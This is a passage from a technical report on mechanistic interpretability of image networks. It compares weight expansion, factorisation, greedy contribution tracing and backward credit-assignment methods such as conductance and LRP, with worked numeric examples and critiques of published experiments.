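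W(o, c, u, v) = Σ B(o, m, u, v) · A(m, c), summed over the bottleneck channels m

This leaves out the ReLU in the bottleneck, which can change what a weight means. Suppose a bottleneck unit computes ReLU(a − b) and feeds the target with weight 2. The combined weights are 2 for a and −2 for b, which makes b look like an inhibitor. With a = 1 and b = 3, they give an effect of −4, but the true effect is 0. b can cancel the excitation from a, but it can't push the target below its level when both are zero.

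Other branches apply max pooling and then a 1×1 convolution, which has one weight per earlier channel and no spatial grid. One convention copies that weight to every position in the pooling window, so a weight w and a 3×3 window give nine weights of w. Another replaces max pooling with average pooling, which gives nine weights of w/9. ProGamerGov (2020) proposed this option for Captum, a software library for interpreting networks. Copying is right if only one of the nine units is active, and averaging if all nine have the same value. The choice affects how pooled channels rank against those in other branches.

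### Expanded weights between distant layers

The same multiplication can continue through any number of layers. Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. To compute them, they replace each non-linear operation with the nearest linear one, or leave it out, and then take the gradient of a target unit with respect to the earlier layer. This is the backward pass used to measure effective receptive fields, except that the linear network gives the same gradient for every image.

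In a one-dimensional network with one channel per layer, a lower filter [1, 2] and an upper filter [1, 1], the target unit adds two neighbouring middle units, x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ + 2x₃. Its expanded weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are therefore 1, 3 and 2. The 3 is the sum of two paths from x₂, with weights 2 and 1. In general, the expanded weight between two units is the sum over all paths between them of the product of the weights along each path. The gradient for an actual image leaves out every path through a ReLU that is off.

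Expanding the weights can make a target easier to understand. One InceptionV1 channel responds to black and white in the centre of its window, and its strongest inputs in the previous layer are channels that compare black and white with colour. Its expanded weights to the layer before that show a simpler overall pattern, in which the channel responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

Weights expanded over several layers often form smooth shapes. Voss and colleagues compare these shapes to electron orbitals and do not know how to interpret them. Some of the smoothness may come from repeated convolution, which also produced the bell shape in the previous section. Comparing the shapes with those in an untrained network would help separate the effect of convolution from the effect of training.

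Removing the ReLUs discards information about when each path is active. A middle unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1, is active only when both inputs are 1, while one that computes ReLU(a + b) is active when either is 1. A target fed by the first unit has the same expanded weights as a target fed by the second, because the gradient doesn't depend on the bias that distinguishes "and" from "or".

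It can also make a strong dependence vanish. Some InceptionV1 channels respond to fine texture (high frequency) on one side of their window and smooth areas (low frequency) on the other. A boundary detector in the next layer combines channels that have opposite preferences, so it responds whichever side is textured. In simplified form, with L and R standing for texture on the left and right, it computes

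ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L) = |L − R|

The expanded weights of L and R are both 1 − 1 = 0, yet the target's value is 1 when only one side is textured and 0 when both are. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector, where the expanded weights made the detector appear unaffected by a texture channel two layers back.

They suggest looking instead at the largest gradient any input could produce, the gradient for a particular image, or the main patterns among gradients for many images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) treats positive and negative influences separately. In the simplified example, separate totals for the positive and negative paths would give L the values 1 and −1, which at least reveals the conflict. The article still calls linearisation a poor approximation of the network's behaviour, but recommends the result as a guide to what would happen downstream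 if the units in between were active.

### Grouping channels by factorisation

When too many grids are worth looking at, it may be possible to describe them with a few groups of channels. Both Distill articles use a one-sided form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights as

w(o, c, u, v) ≈ Σ S(o, u, v, f) · C(f, c), summed over a small number of factors f

Each factor has a list C of nonnegative channel weights and a spatial pattern S whose values can be positive or negative. For example, suppose a target has weights 4, 2, −3 and −3 to four channels on its left, and −4, −2, 3 and 3 to the same channels on its right. Two factors reproduce all eight numbers. One has channel weights 2, 1, 0 and 0 and spatial weights 2 and −2, and the other has channel weights 0, 0, 1 and 1 and spatial weights −3 and 3. If channel weights could be negative, a single factor could fit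 the numbers just as well, but it would combine two groups of channels with opposite roles.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports nearly this pattern in InceptionV1. The paper describes fifteen channels in one layer that respond to a change from fine to smooth texture, each at its own orientation. Factorising the expanded weights from an earlier layer to six of these channels gave two factors. In tests with artificial patterns of varying frequency and orientation, one factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation had little effect on either. Their spatial patterns were close to mirror images, with one factor exciting the target where the other inhibited it. The target's orientation therefore comes from how the filter arranges the two factors in space.

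The bottleneck may have helped produce such a clean result, since it already forces all the combined grids to be mixtures of a few lists of channel weights. The authors raise this possibility, but they then found similar factors in other networks, including some without that bottleneck, so the bottleneck is probably not the whole explanation.

Factorisation also makes it possible to compare all the targets in a layer at a glance. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reduced each target's weights to three factors and displayed them as red, green and blue. In the last convolutional layer of several ImageNet networks, almost every target's weights formed horizontal stripes. These targets depend on the relative vertical position of earlier units but hardly on their horizontal position.

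The authors tested possible causes by retraining. Rotating the training images by 90° turned the stripes vertical in InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The stripes disappeared in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 when the authors removed global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the final classification. VGG-19 kept its stripes, so the pooling cannot be the only cause.

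Factors have drawbacks as units of analysis. ReLUs act on channels, so a factor has no ReLU of its own. Each target may need a different set of factors, which makes it hard to connect the results across a network. A factor can also mix opposing features. For a boundary detector, the basic method puts detectors of high-to-low and low-to-high transitions into one component, although the analysis is meant to separate them.

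### Possible influence and actual influence

Weights show what effect an earlier channel could have on a target over all possible inputs, but its actual effect depends on which inputs occur. A channel with a weight of 5 that takes the value 1 on one image in 10,000 adds an average of 0.0005 to the target's sum. A channel with a weight of 0.5 that takes the value 2 on half the images adds an average of 0.5, a thousand times as much.

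An input's effect also depends on which other inputs are active. Suppose a target unit computes ReLU(10a + 5b − 8), where a and b are each 0 or 1. Changing b from 0 to 1 raises the target from 2 to 7 when a is 1, but leaves it at 0 when a is 0. If a and b are never both 1 in real images, removing b never changes the target on those images, despite its large weight.

The clearest measurements of this problem come from a small language model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct weights between its inputs, internal features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight affected the model's predictions and, for a sample of the weights, whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse. The largest weight from the input "IN" to any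 output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight affected the predictions about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same input.

Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of weights with the least effect, which raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 (its training loss had ended near 3.33). Removing weights by size did considerably more damage. For some features, though, the largest weights were also among the most useful, and they conclude that weights are "not inherently misleading".

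They attribute large but useless weights to compression, because the model passes thousands of features through a space with 256 dimensions. InceptionV1's bottlenecks also compress many channels into few, so its combined weights could contain similar noise, but these experiments do not show how much. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, built small artificial networks in which useful and useless weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. In preliminary tests, they tried scoring each weight by its average effect or by how often it had an effect, both of which require data.

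Many small weights can together have a large effect. If every channel involved has the value 1, five weights of 1 contribute 5, while 200 weights of 0.05 contribute 10. The 200 weights would contribute only about 0.7 if their signs were random. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a network's behaviour depends on this long tail of small weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoided the tail by forcing most weights in language models to be zero, and found small circuits with a few understandable connections. But these models are somewhat less capable, and it remains uncertain what their circuits reveal about ordinary networks.

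One argument for reading the weights is that it requires no dataset, whereas the results of an image-based method depend on which images a researcher selects. If a channel responds to something missing from the sample, its activations on those images won't show this, but a large weight might. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the compiled instructions of a program, which determine its behaviour on every input. Even weights that rarely matter on ordinary images are real connections, and Olah, Turner and Conerly mention a hypothesis that they help to cause adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Someone who wants to know how a network could fail on unusual images may need to examine these weights.

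The answer is sound for the numbers themselves but less so for their interpretation, because researchers label channels partly by looking at images and usually need images to correct for scale. They can, however, test predictions based on a reading of the weights. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) went further and set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The artificial network's curve detectors responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations.

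## Following the strongest contributors back, layer by layer

A researcher can find out what a target unit used on a particular photograph by multiplying each of the unit's input values by its weight. Repeating the calculation for the earlier units with the largest products traces the contributions back through the network, one layer at a time, to the image.

### Activation times weight

On a given image, the contribution of the earlier unit in channel c, at row u and column v of the target's window, is

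q(c, u, v) = w(o, c, u, v) · x(c, s·i + u − p, s·j + v − p)

These products and the bias add up exactly to the target's value before the ReLU, because they are the terms the layer sums. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, the corrected weights and bias from the previous section replace the originals.

Suppose a target has a bias of −0.5 and takes input from four earlier units:

| Earlier unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
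|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The target's value is 2 + 3 − 1.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 3, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The first unit has the largest weight, but the second makes the largest contribution. The fourth has a positive weight but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The second unit's contribution equals the target's value only by coincidence, since it supplies 60% of the positive total of 5, and the third unit and the bias subtract 2.

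These contributions use a baseline of zero, which favours channels that are always active. If the first unit averages 0.2 over many images and the second averages 2.8, their contributions relative to those averages are 2·(1 − 0.2) = 1.6 and 1·(3 − 2.8) = 0.2, and the order reverses. The zero baseline is right for finding where the target's value came from, and the average is better for finding what was unusual about this image.

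### The tracing procedure

A trace of one target on one image takes six steps:

1. Run the network on the image and store the output of every layer.
2. Choose a target channel and find the position where its value is highest. The unit at that position is the target.
3. Crop the window of the layer below that feeds the target, including all of its channels.
4. Multiply every value in the crop by its weight.
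5. Keep the units with the largest positive products, for example the top five.
6. Treat each kept unit as a new target and repeat from step 3, until the trace reaches the image or another chosen layer.

The crop in step 3 loses nothing, because units outside the window have no connection to the target. A trace starts to lose information only at step 5. *TraceNet* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses cropping alone to save computation when outlining the object that a phone user taps. It works backwards from the tap to find the window needed in each layer, then skips the convolutions outside those windows. Where one layer feeds several later ones, it finds the later windows first, so that the earlier window covers all of them. It never compares activations or weights, and keeps everything that could affect the result.

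Layers other than convolutions need their own rules. A max-pooling unit copies one value from its window, so the trace moves to the position of that value in the same channel. This can overstate how much the output depends on that position. In the pooling example from the first section, a window holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 gives 6. The trace assigns the whole 6 to one unit, but without that unit the output would still be 5. Average pooling works like a convolution with equal weights, so in a window of four, each value contributes a quarter of itself.

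At a skip connection, a trace can follow both the copied value and the output of the block's convolutions, or only the larger of the two. This choice does not arise at the parallel branches of InceptionV1, because the network concatenates their outputs, so each channel comes from only one branch.

A unit in a fully connected layer takes input from every unit in the layer below, so there is no window to crop. If the layer below is a grid, each kept unit has a channel, a row and a column, and the trace continues from there. At the input layer, the image values can be negative, because many networks subtract the average colour first. A dark pixel under a negative weight then makes a positive contribution.

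Some networks have no class unit to start from because they classify an image by comparing its final outputs with those of a labelled example. If the network computes the similarity score by multiplying the two sets of outputs channel by channel and adding the products, each product is that channel's contribution to the score, and the trace can start from the channels with the largest products.

### Tracing a label back to pixels

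In *CNN Fixations*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) used a trace of this kind to find the pixels behind a network's prediction. They called these points fixations, after the places where human eyes come to rest. Their method starts from the unit for the predicted class, but it can start from any unit. It needs one forward pass and no gradients.

The method keeps every unit with a positive product in fully connected layers, but only one unit per target in convolutional layers. To choose that unit, it adds up the products within each channel of the crop, selects the channel with the largest total, and then selects a position in that channel. It follows the maximum through pooling layers and the larger branch at each skip connection. When two targets lead to the same unit, it merges them.

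Summing the products in each channel can select a different channel than taking the largest single product. If one channel has nine products of 1 and another has a single product of 4, the first has the larger sum, 9 to 4. The trace then continues from one unit in that channel, which contributed only 1.

Mopuri and colleagues considered either selecting the position of the largest product in the winning channel or staying at the target's own position. They found no significant difference and used the second method in their experiments because it takes less computation. Under that rule, only VGG-16's five pooling layers can move the trace sideways, each by selecting one position from a 2×2 window. A trace from a unit in the final 7×7 map must therefore end inside one block of 32×32 pixels, although the unit's theoretical receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Pixels outside the block can contribute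 heavily without appearing in the result.

The main test was to locate objects in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For each image, Mopuri and colleagues drew a box around the traced pixels. They counted a success if the network's label was correct and the overlap between this box and the true one was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. The table gives the percentage of failures:

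| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-Fixations | 65.70 | 55.22 | 57.53 | 54.31 | 56.72 |
| Gradient of the class score | 65.17 | 61.12 | 61.31 | 57.97 | 67.49 |
| CAM | 67.19 (modified network) | 57.20 (modified network) | 60.09 | 48.34 | 55.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 71.16 | 56.51 | 74.26 | 64.84 | 75.29 |
| cMWP | 72.31 | 64.18 | 69.25 | 65.94 | 64.97 |

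CAM adds up the maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by each channel's connection to the class, and works only in networks that end with global average pooling. Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients instead. cMWP shares credit among all inputs, as do the other methods of its kind covered in the next section. CNN-Fixations ranked first on two networks and second on the other three.

Part of this result may come from tuning. Before drawing the box, Mopuri and colleagues discarded any point that had fewer than 5% of all the points inside a circle around it. They chose the percentage and the circle's radius on separate images, whereas CAM and Grad-CAM kept the thresholds from their original papers. The methods also work at different layers, since CNN-Fixations goes down to the pixels and Grad-CAM stops at a coarse late map. Rao (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution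 Methods*, argues that only comparisons at the same layer are fair, and found that some apparent differences between methods effectively vanished when they were compared this way.

The test also provides little evidence about the convolutional part of the trace. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers determine which blocks of the 7×7 grid the trace enters, and the convolutions only select pixels within those blocks. The fully connected layers are not very selective, because they keep any active unit that has a positive weight to at least one kept unit above it. With ten kept units and weights equally likely to be positive or negative, only about one active unit in 1,024 would be dropped. The box may therefore depend mostly on where the last convolutional map is active.

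In other experiments, on photographs of bikes, cars and people, the traced pixels matched the objects with a precision of 64.88%, compared with 60.09% for Grad-CAM and 36.88% for the gradient. But on objects from PASCAL VOC 2007, the trace and the gradient both had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.36.

In several misclassified photographs, the trace led to a second object that matched the network's answer but not the official label, which plausibly explains the error. Mopuri and colleagues also traced two images that an attack called DeepFool had altered slightly to change the network's answer. The traces from the new, wrong answers still covered the original object. The paper presents this as robustness, but a trace that looks much the same before and after the attack doesn't show which evidence changed the answer.

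### Variations on the method

*How you see me* (Gandikota and Mishra, 2018) applies nearly the same procedure to VGG-19. One difference is that its published algorithm adds the target's bias to every product before checking which are positive. In the four-input example, the bias of −0.5 changes the contributions to 1.5, 2.5, −2 and −0.5, and the algorithm keeps the same two units. With a bias of +0.5, it would also keep the inactive fourth unit, which would score 0.5. The bias belongs to the target, not to any single input, so it is better to leave it out.

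Gandikota and Mishra tested the method on MSRA-B, a collection of photographs that each contain a prominent object. The traced regions covered most of the objects (recall 0.8), but about half of the marked area lay outside them (precision 0.5). They attribute the low precision to the network's attention to the background. The blur and threshold they applied to the traced pixels could also have enlarged the regions. They chose both settings after trying several values.

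Their stated inspiration was the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. It stores the best route to every state at each step and chooses among complete routes at the end. A trace that keeps only the strongest contributors at each layer isn't guaranteed to find the best route, because it may already have discarded the start of that route.

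In *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*, Konam, Quah and colleagues (2017) ranked the units within each of three layers of VGG-16, instead of following connections, and took the top five from each layer. They then found the image patch corresponding to each of these units and used a separate classifier to label the patch as, for example, an eye, a paw or fur. They compared four rankings, based on the sum or the variance of either the activations or the weights around a unit.

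The test used 360 images of polar bears, dogs and people. With the activation sum, 93% of the patches contained part of the object, compared with 54% for randomly chosen units. This criterion is lenient, since a few pixels of the object were enough. The activation sum had a smaller advantage on the labels, with 69.7% correct compared with 61.4% for random units. Random units did well partly because "none" was one of the possible labels.

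APPLE can find units that respond to the object, but it can't show that one of them feeds another. The top five units in one layer may contribute little to the top five in the next. The weight rankings exclude only units with negative activations. VGG-16's ReLUs never produce negative activations, so as written these rankings would be the same for every image. All four rankings still scored between 91% and 93%, which suggests that this test can't distinguish a unit's importance on one image from its general tendencies.

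Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, selected units using many perturbed copies of an image instead of the image alone. The selection therefore depends less on the image's exact pixel values, although it is still based on a single photograph.

### From one image to a whole channel

A trace on one photograph shows what one unit used once. To describe a channel, a researcher can repeat the trace on many images and average the results. Every unit in a channel has a window of the same shape, so the crops line up once each is centred on its own target. (Crops at the image border contain padding and are best left out.)

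The four-input example can be extended to three images:

| | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Fourth unit | Target's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions on image 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Contributions on image 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Contributions on image 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Average | 3.33 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 4.5 |

The second unit contributed most on the first image, but the first unit contributes more on average. The averages still add up, since 3.33 + 2 − 0.5 + 0.17 − 0.5 = 4.5.

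The weight is the same on every image, so the average contribution is the weight multiplied by the average activation at that place in the window. This average covers only windows around strongly active targets, unlike the correction for scale in the previous section, so it reflects which inputs occur together with the target's preferred pattern.

Averages can also hide how often a channel contributes. An earlier channel that contributes 1 on every image has the same average as one that contributes 10 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest. Counting how often each channel ranks among the strongest contributors separates the two cases. Subtracting the average contribution over randomly chosen windows removes channels that are active everywhere.

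Researchers can average the image crops as well as the contributions. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) does this for groups of similar feature vectors, each consisting of the values of all channels at one position. Similar vectors tended to come from crops with similar centres, even when the crops were large, which fits the earlier finding that influence concentrates in the middle of the receptive field. Averaging pixels blurs anything that changes position, though, so a part that appears on the left in half the crops and on the right in the others may disappear from the average.

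The choice of images limits what can be concluded about a channel, because its strongest activations may not represent its weaker responses. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) recommends checking a channel on many images before trusting an interpretation, such as that it responds to the wheels that recur across photographs of cars. Rao likewise combined maps from many inputs to reveal trends that individual examples don't show.

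When a channel responds to several different things, averaging contributions over all its images may not accurately describe its response to any of them. If half the images show cats and half show cars, the average mixes the contributors for both. Grouping the images by their strongest contributors before averaging can separate the two. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* supports this approach with a different method. It found that a channel's response to particular images can require a smaller part of the network than its responses in general, and that several of these smaller parts combine in a channel that responds to different things.

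### What a greedy trace can miss

Keeping only the strongest contributor at each layer can lead to a unit of little importance. Suppose a target's value is 9, the sum of two earlier units, P = 5 and Q = 4. P is the sum of ten earlier units worth 0.5 each, while Q copies a single unit worth 4. The trace follows P to one of its ten inputs, which supplied about 6% of the target's value, and misses the unit that Q copies, which supplied 44%.

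A wider search solves this example. If the trace keeps both P and Q and carries their contributions down to the next layer, the unit behind Q scores 4 and each of the others scores 0.5. If a unit feeds both P and Q, its two scores should be added. A search wide enough to keep every unit becomes a rule for sharing credit among all inputs.

The losses compound with depth. If the kept units supply 60% of the positive contributions at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, the trace retains 0.6¹³, or about 0.1%, of the original total by the time it reaches the image. At 90% per layer, it retains about 25%. A trace over two or three layers is therefore much easier to defend than one that runs to the pixels. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that select important units and then join them into a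 circuit, because these methods do not measure what each path contributes. A later part of this report covers exact scores for whole paths.

Any cut-off is also partly arbitrary. The top five units may supply nearly all of the positive total for one target and almost none of it for another. If all 576 inputs of a 3×3 filter over 64 channels contributed equally, the top five would supply less than 1%. It is more consistent to keep the smallest set of units that supplies a fixed share of the positive total, such as 90%. In the four-input example, the top contributor supplies 60% and the first two together supply 100%, so this rule keeps two.

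Fewer units do not necessarily make a better explanation. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, 2021) found that pathways chosen as the smallest group of units that reproduces a network's response do not necessarily carry the critical information from the input. The paper proposes selecting units by their contribution to the response instead. This supports ranking units by contribution but doesn't determine where to stop.

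Following only the largest positive contributions also misses inhibition. If four units contribute 10, −9.5, 1 and 0.5, the trace follows the first, although the second cancels nearly all of it. Keeping the largest negative contributions as well shows the conflict. Signs then multiply along a path, so a unit that inhibits an inhibitor counts as support for the target.

Even that leaves out inactive inhibitors. In the simplified boundary detector |L − R| from the previous section, suppose the texture is only on the left, so L = 1 and R = 0. The trace leads back to L, and R contributes nothing. Yet the target depends on R, since R = 1 would turn it off. Using a second image with texture on both sides as the baseline reveals this dependence, because R differs between the two images. Choosing such an image requires some idea of what the inhibitor might be.

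Following single channels also assumes that they are sensible units of analysis. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) rejects this assumption because many channels respond to unrelated things. It uses the vector of all channels at one position, paired with the effective receptive field for the particular image. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, defends single channels and blames most of the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the channels in the last layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, traces through newer networks should be easier to read than traces through networks from the 2010s, but they would still discard small contributions.

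A trace also needs a control, because even an untrained network has a largest product at every layer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several kinds of explanation method can produce plausible results on networks with random weights. Repeating the trace with the same images on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the pattern could come from the architecture and images alone. This control is still needed when the same earlier channel ranks first on many images, because an untrained network's fixed weights can also produce this consistency.

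## Sharing out credit by backward propagation

Backward propagation gives every earlier unit a share of the target's value, however small, and passes all the shares down together. This avoids the losses from keeping only the strongest contributors, which grow with every layer. One backward pass from the target, like the one used to measure effective receptive fields, assigns shares in every earlier layer. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) identifies the rule for moving scores between adjacent layers as the essential difference between backward-propagation methods.

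Most experiments start the backward pass at the unit for a class, such as "tabby cat". The same formulas apply to a hidden unit, because they don't involve the layers above the unit where the pass starts.

### Gradient times activation

The simplest score for an earlier unit with value a is that value multiplied by the gradient of the target y:

score = a · ∂y/∂a

Between adjacent layers, the gradient is the weight, provided the target's ReLU is on. The scores in the four-input example are therefore the same contributions as before, 2, 3, −1.5 and 0. Over several layers, the gradient adds up the effects of all active paths, so a unit that feeds the target through many weak paths gets credit for all of them.

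This score's weakness is that a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives an example in which a hidden unit has the value h = 2 and the output is min(h, 1). (The paper prints max, but the argument needs min.) The output is 1 and would fall to 0 if h did, yet the gradient is zero, so h gets no credit. This problem, called saturation, can occur in ReLU networks, since min(h, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − h).

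The score can also be too large. If the output is max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the score for h is 1.1. Dhamdhere and colleagues use an h just below 1 to make this point. The gradient there is actually zero, but the point holds for h just above 1.

### Conductance

Integrated gradients, an earlier method for scoring pixels, collects gradients along a whole range of inputs. It moves in a straight line from a baseline image x′, often black, to the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

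IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂y/∂x(i) dα, for α from 0 to 1

with the gradient taken at the image x′ + α(x − x′). Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden units by splitting each pixel's gradient into the parts that pass through each unit h. The total that passes through h is its conductance:

Cond(h) = Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ (∂y/∂h) · (∂h/∂x(i)) dα, summed over the pixels i

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer. To compute it, one can fade the image in by small steps, multiply ∂y/∂h at each step by the change in h, and add up the products. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 while h rises from 0 to 1 and zero afterwards, so the conductance is 1, which is the whole output. In the other example, the conductance is 0.1, which is also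 the whole output.

In the four-input example, suppose all four values rise together from zero. At a fraction α of their final values, the sum before the ReLU is 3.5α − 0.5, so the ReLU is off for the first seventh of the rise and on for the rest. Each contribution therefore shrinks to six sevenths of its size, giving 1.71, 2.57, −1.29 and 0, which add up to 3. In a real network the hidden values rarely rise in step as the image fades in, so the shares would differ somewhat.

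Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the method on GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They scored each channel by adding up the conductances of its units, with a class score as the target. For 100 ImageNet photographs, they removed the top ten channels one at a time and compared each channel's score with the resulting drop in the class score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.07 for activation alone. They argue that the test favours gradient times activation because removing one channel is much like taking a gradient in one large step.

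Conductance did better at finding small groups of useful channels. It took the removal of 3.7 top channels on average to change the predicted label, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Another test used each score to select channels for simple classifiers on four tasks. With five channels, the average accuracy was 68.85% for conductance and 56.94% for gradient times activation. With twenty, the difference was smaller, at 87.79% against 84.39%. Gradient times activation, which takes less compute, is still the better choice for predicting the effect of removing a single channel.

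Shrikumar and colleagues also compared conductance with DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference input instead of gradients. DeepLIFT was faster and gave strong results, but it lacks some of conductance's theoretical properties.

### Relevance propagation and Excitation Backprop

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, gives the target a relevance R, usually equal to its value. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If z(i, j) is the value of earlier unit i times its weight to later unit j, and z(j) is the sum of these products, the basic rule is

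R(i) = Σ R(j) · z(i, j)/z(j), summed over the later units j

In the four-input example, z(j) is 3.5 without the bias. Dividing the value 3 in these proportions gives the same shares as conductance. If z(j) includes the bias, it is 3, and the inputs' shares are 2, 3, −1.5 and 0, with −0.5 left for the bias. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that LRP with this rule matches gradient times input in networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling.

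When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the basic rule can produce enormous shares. With contributions of 10 and −9.9, a unit that receives a relevance of 1 passes down 100 and −99. One variant, LRP-ε, adds a small constant to the denominator. Another ignores negative contributions altogether:

R(i) = Σ R(j) · z⁺(i, j)/Σ z⁺(k, j), where z⁺ = max(0, z) and the lower sum runs over all inputs k of unit j

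This positive-only rule splits the value 3 into 1.2 and 1.8. The third unit gets nothing, although it lowered the target by 1.5. An intermediate version multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1.

Excitation Backprop arrives at the positive-only rule through probability. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) describe a random walk that starts at the target and moves down one layer at a time. From later unit j it moves to earlier unit i with probability

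P(i | j) = a(i) · w(i, j)/Σ a(k) · w(k, j)

where only connections with nonnegative weights count. The score of an earlier unit is the probability that the walk reaches it, which is Σ P(i | j) · P(j) over the later units. In the example, the first two units score 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplied by the target's value, these are again 1.2 and 1.8. The method needs nonnegative activations, so Zhang and colleagues stop it before the image if the network subtracts the average colour.

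| Earlier unit | Gradient times activation | Conductance, or basic LRP without the bias | LRP with α = 2, β = 1, without the bias | Positive-only LRP, or Excitation Backprop times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.71 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Second | 3 | 2.57 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Third | −1.5 | −1.29 | −3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the map for "elephant" covered a zebra in the same photograph. To correct this, they run a second walk from an imaginary unit whose weights have the opposite signs, and subtract its result from that of the first. In the four-input example, all the probability in the second walk goes to the third input, so the difference is 0.4, 0.6, −1 and 0, and the inhibitor now has a negative value. They then set negative values in the final map to zero, so the inhibitor is again missing from it. This contrastive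 version is the cMWP that Mopuri and colleagues compared with their traces.

### What conservation guarantees

A rule conserves credit if the shares in every layer add up to the target's value. *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) describes this property for probabilities, whose sum stays the same from layer to layer. Conductance has a version called completeness, in which the scores in a layer add up to the target's value on the image minus its value on the baseline.

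Conservation lets us read shares as percentages, but the shares can still be wrong. Suppose a target has a bias of 2.9 and one active input that contributes 0.1. A rule that leaves out the bias assigns the input the full value of 3, thirty times what it contributed. Gradient times activation assigns it 0.1 and leaves 2.9 unassigned. This is more informative, although the unassigned amounts accumulate over the layers. The difference between the target's value and the sum of the shares is the amount the biases supplied.

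Saturation can break conservation. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − h) with h = 2, the ReLU is off and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. Basic LRP without the bias would divide by zero. Excitation Backprop sets the probabilities to zero when a unit has no active excitatory input, so the credit disappears. Conductance still assigns 1 to h because it includes the range over which changing h changes the output.

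If the target is off, its value is zero and there may be nothing to divide. In the first section's example, the contributions are 6, 0 and −8. Gradient times activation, basic LRP and conductance from a zero baseline all assign zero to every input, including the one that keeps the target off. Starting from the sum before the ReLU, which is −2, restores the contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many such failures to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as the baseline, and recommends reporting those choices.

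### Concept Relevance Propagation

Relevance that reaches the early layers mixes credit that came through many channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) separate this credit by channel in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They run LRP backward to a chosen layer, set the relevance of all but the chosen channels to zero, and continue the backward pass. A pass that starts at "dog" and keeps only a fur channel shows which pixels supported "dog" through that channel.

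The same calculation measures how one channel depends on another in the layer below. Each unit in the later channel j sends relevance to each unit in the earlier channel i, and adding up all these amounts gives

R(i ← j) = Σ R(q, j) · z(p, i; q, j)/z(q, j), summed over positions p in channel i and q in channel j

Here z(p, i; q, j) is the contribution of one earlier unit to one later unit. Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a late channel in a VGG-16 network, which they labelled "animal on branch". For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, its strongest inputs included channels for horizontal wood, knobby brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. Their graph shows two such inputs per channel over two layers, which is a small selection of the dependencies.

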